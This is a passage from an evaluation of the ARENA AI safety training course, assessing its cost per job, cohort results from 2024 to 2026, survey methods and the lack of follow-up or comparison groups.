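The cost per job could be too high, because some of the 24 people still looking for work may have found it a few months later. It could also be too low, because it assumes that all four jobs were due to ARENA. The reader who found the grant asked how four people had got through hiring so quickly, and what would have happened without the course. This matters because anyone who already had an offer on the first day did not get it through ARENA. If only one of the four jobs was due to the course, the cost per job rises to about £246,000.

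Even when ARENA does help someone get a job, the field may not gain a researcher. LISA's founders had argued that there were more trained people than jobs. If so, a graduate who gets a job may take the place of another good applicant. The field would still gain if the graduate was better than the person who missed out, or if a larger supply of skilled people led funders to create more jobs, but a count of jobs doesn't measure either effect.

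### Later courses

Fox moved to an advisory role for the fifth course, in spring 2025, and also advised both 2026 courses. Hindmarch led all three courses and Joly Scriven ran operations, so they deserve more of the credit for the later results than Fox. The table compares the fourth course with those three, using ARENA's 2025 report and its winter and summer 2026 reports.

| | Autumn 2024 | Spring 2025 | Winter 2026 | Summer 2026 |
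|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fox's role | Director | Adviser | Adviser | Adviser |
| Applicants | About 350 | About 350 | About 370 | 571 |
| Participants who finished | 33 | 28 | 29 | 26 |
| Enjoyment, out of 10 | 9.1 | 9.3 | 9.7 | 8.8 |
| Estimated weeks to learn the material alone | 10.2 | 9.3 | 9.4 | 9.6 |
| Confidence that AI safety is the right field, before and after | 7.7 to 8.2 | 7.9 to 8.4 | 8.3 to 8.7 | 7.4 to 8.7 |
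| Full-time AI safety posts confirmed by the end | 4 | 8, most of them held before the course | None reported | 6, all held before the course |

Demand has grown, but the other results show no steady improvement. The number of participants with confirmed posts by the end of the course is weak evidence of what it achieved, because most of the eight who had posts in 2025, and all six in summer 2026, had them before they arrived. ARENA has also admitted more people who already work in the field. Eight of the 26 participants in summer 2026 came from AI safety jobs or fellowships, so a high number of posts partly reflects whom ARENA admitted.

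ARENA deserves credit for disclosing when the offers were made, which it did not do for the fourth course. It has also begun to identify opportunities that came from the course itself. One participant in winter 2026 and two in summer were in hiring processes that came about through ARENA. These cases are more convincing than the headline job counts, but they are few, and a hiring process may not end in a job.

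The surveys have improved too. ARENA now asks about the same skills before and after the course to measure how participants' confidence changes. In summer 2026, average confidence in reinforcement learning rose from 3.0 to 6.0 out of 10, and in testing language models from 3.7 to 7.3. Since people may misjudge what they know, ARENA also asks at the end whether their first answers were accurate. Most of the summer group thought they were, although a significant minority said they had underestimated themselves.

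Participants' confidence is not a direct measure of their skill, and ARENA does not report giving them a test at the end similar to the coding test they take when applying. People who have just spent five enjoyable weeks together may also rate the course generously on the last day. One participant in summer 2026 said the main benefit was having the structure and motivation to do the work, rather than learning faster. If that is common, the estimated weeks of study saved may understate the course's value, because many people would never have finished the material alone.

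The course has probably become more expensive. Open Philanthropy's *Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator* (2025) records a grant of £817,200. If this paid for the fifth, sixth and seventh courses, which had 84 participants in total, it comes to about £9,700 per participant, roughly 30% more than in 2024. Part of the increase may have gone on better housing, and part on new teaching materials that people outside the course can use.

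None of the four reports follows its participants beyond the last day, which is the largest gap, and none compares them with similar people who did not attend. ARENA could do both fairly easily. In 2025 and 2026 it accepted 22 people who could not come because of visas or personal circumstances. They had passed the same tests and interviews as the participants, so ARENA could ask both groups a year later what work they were doing. The groups would be small and might differ in other ways, since a person who cannot get a visa for a course may also find it harder to get a job in London. But the comparison would be better evidence of ARENA's effect than another set of ratings from the last day.
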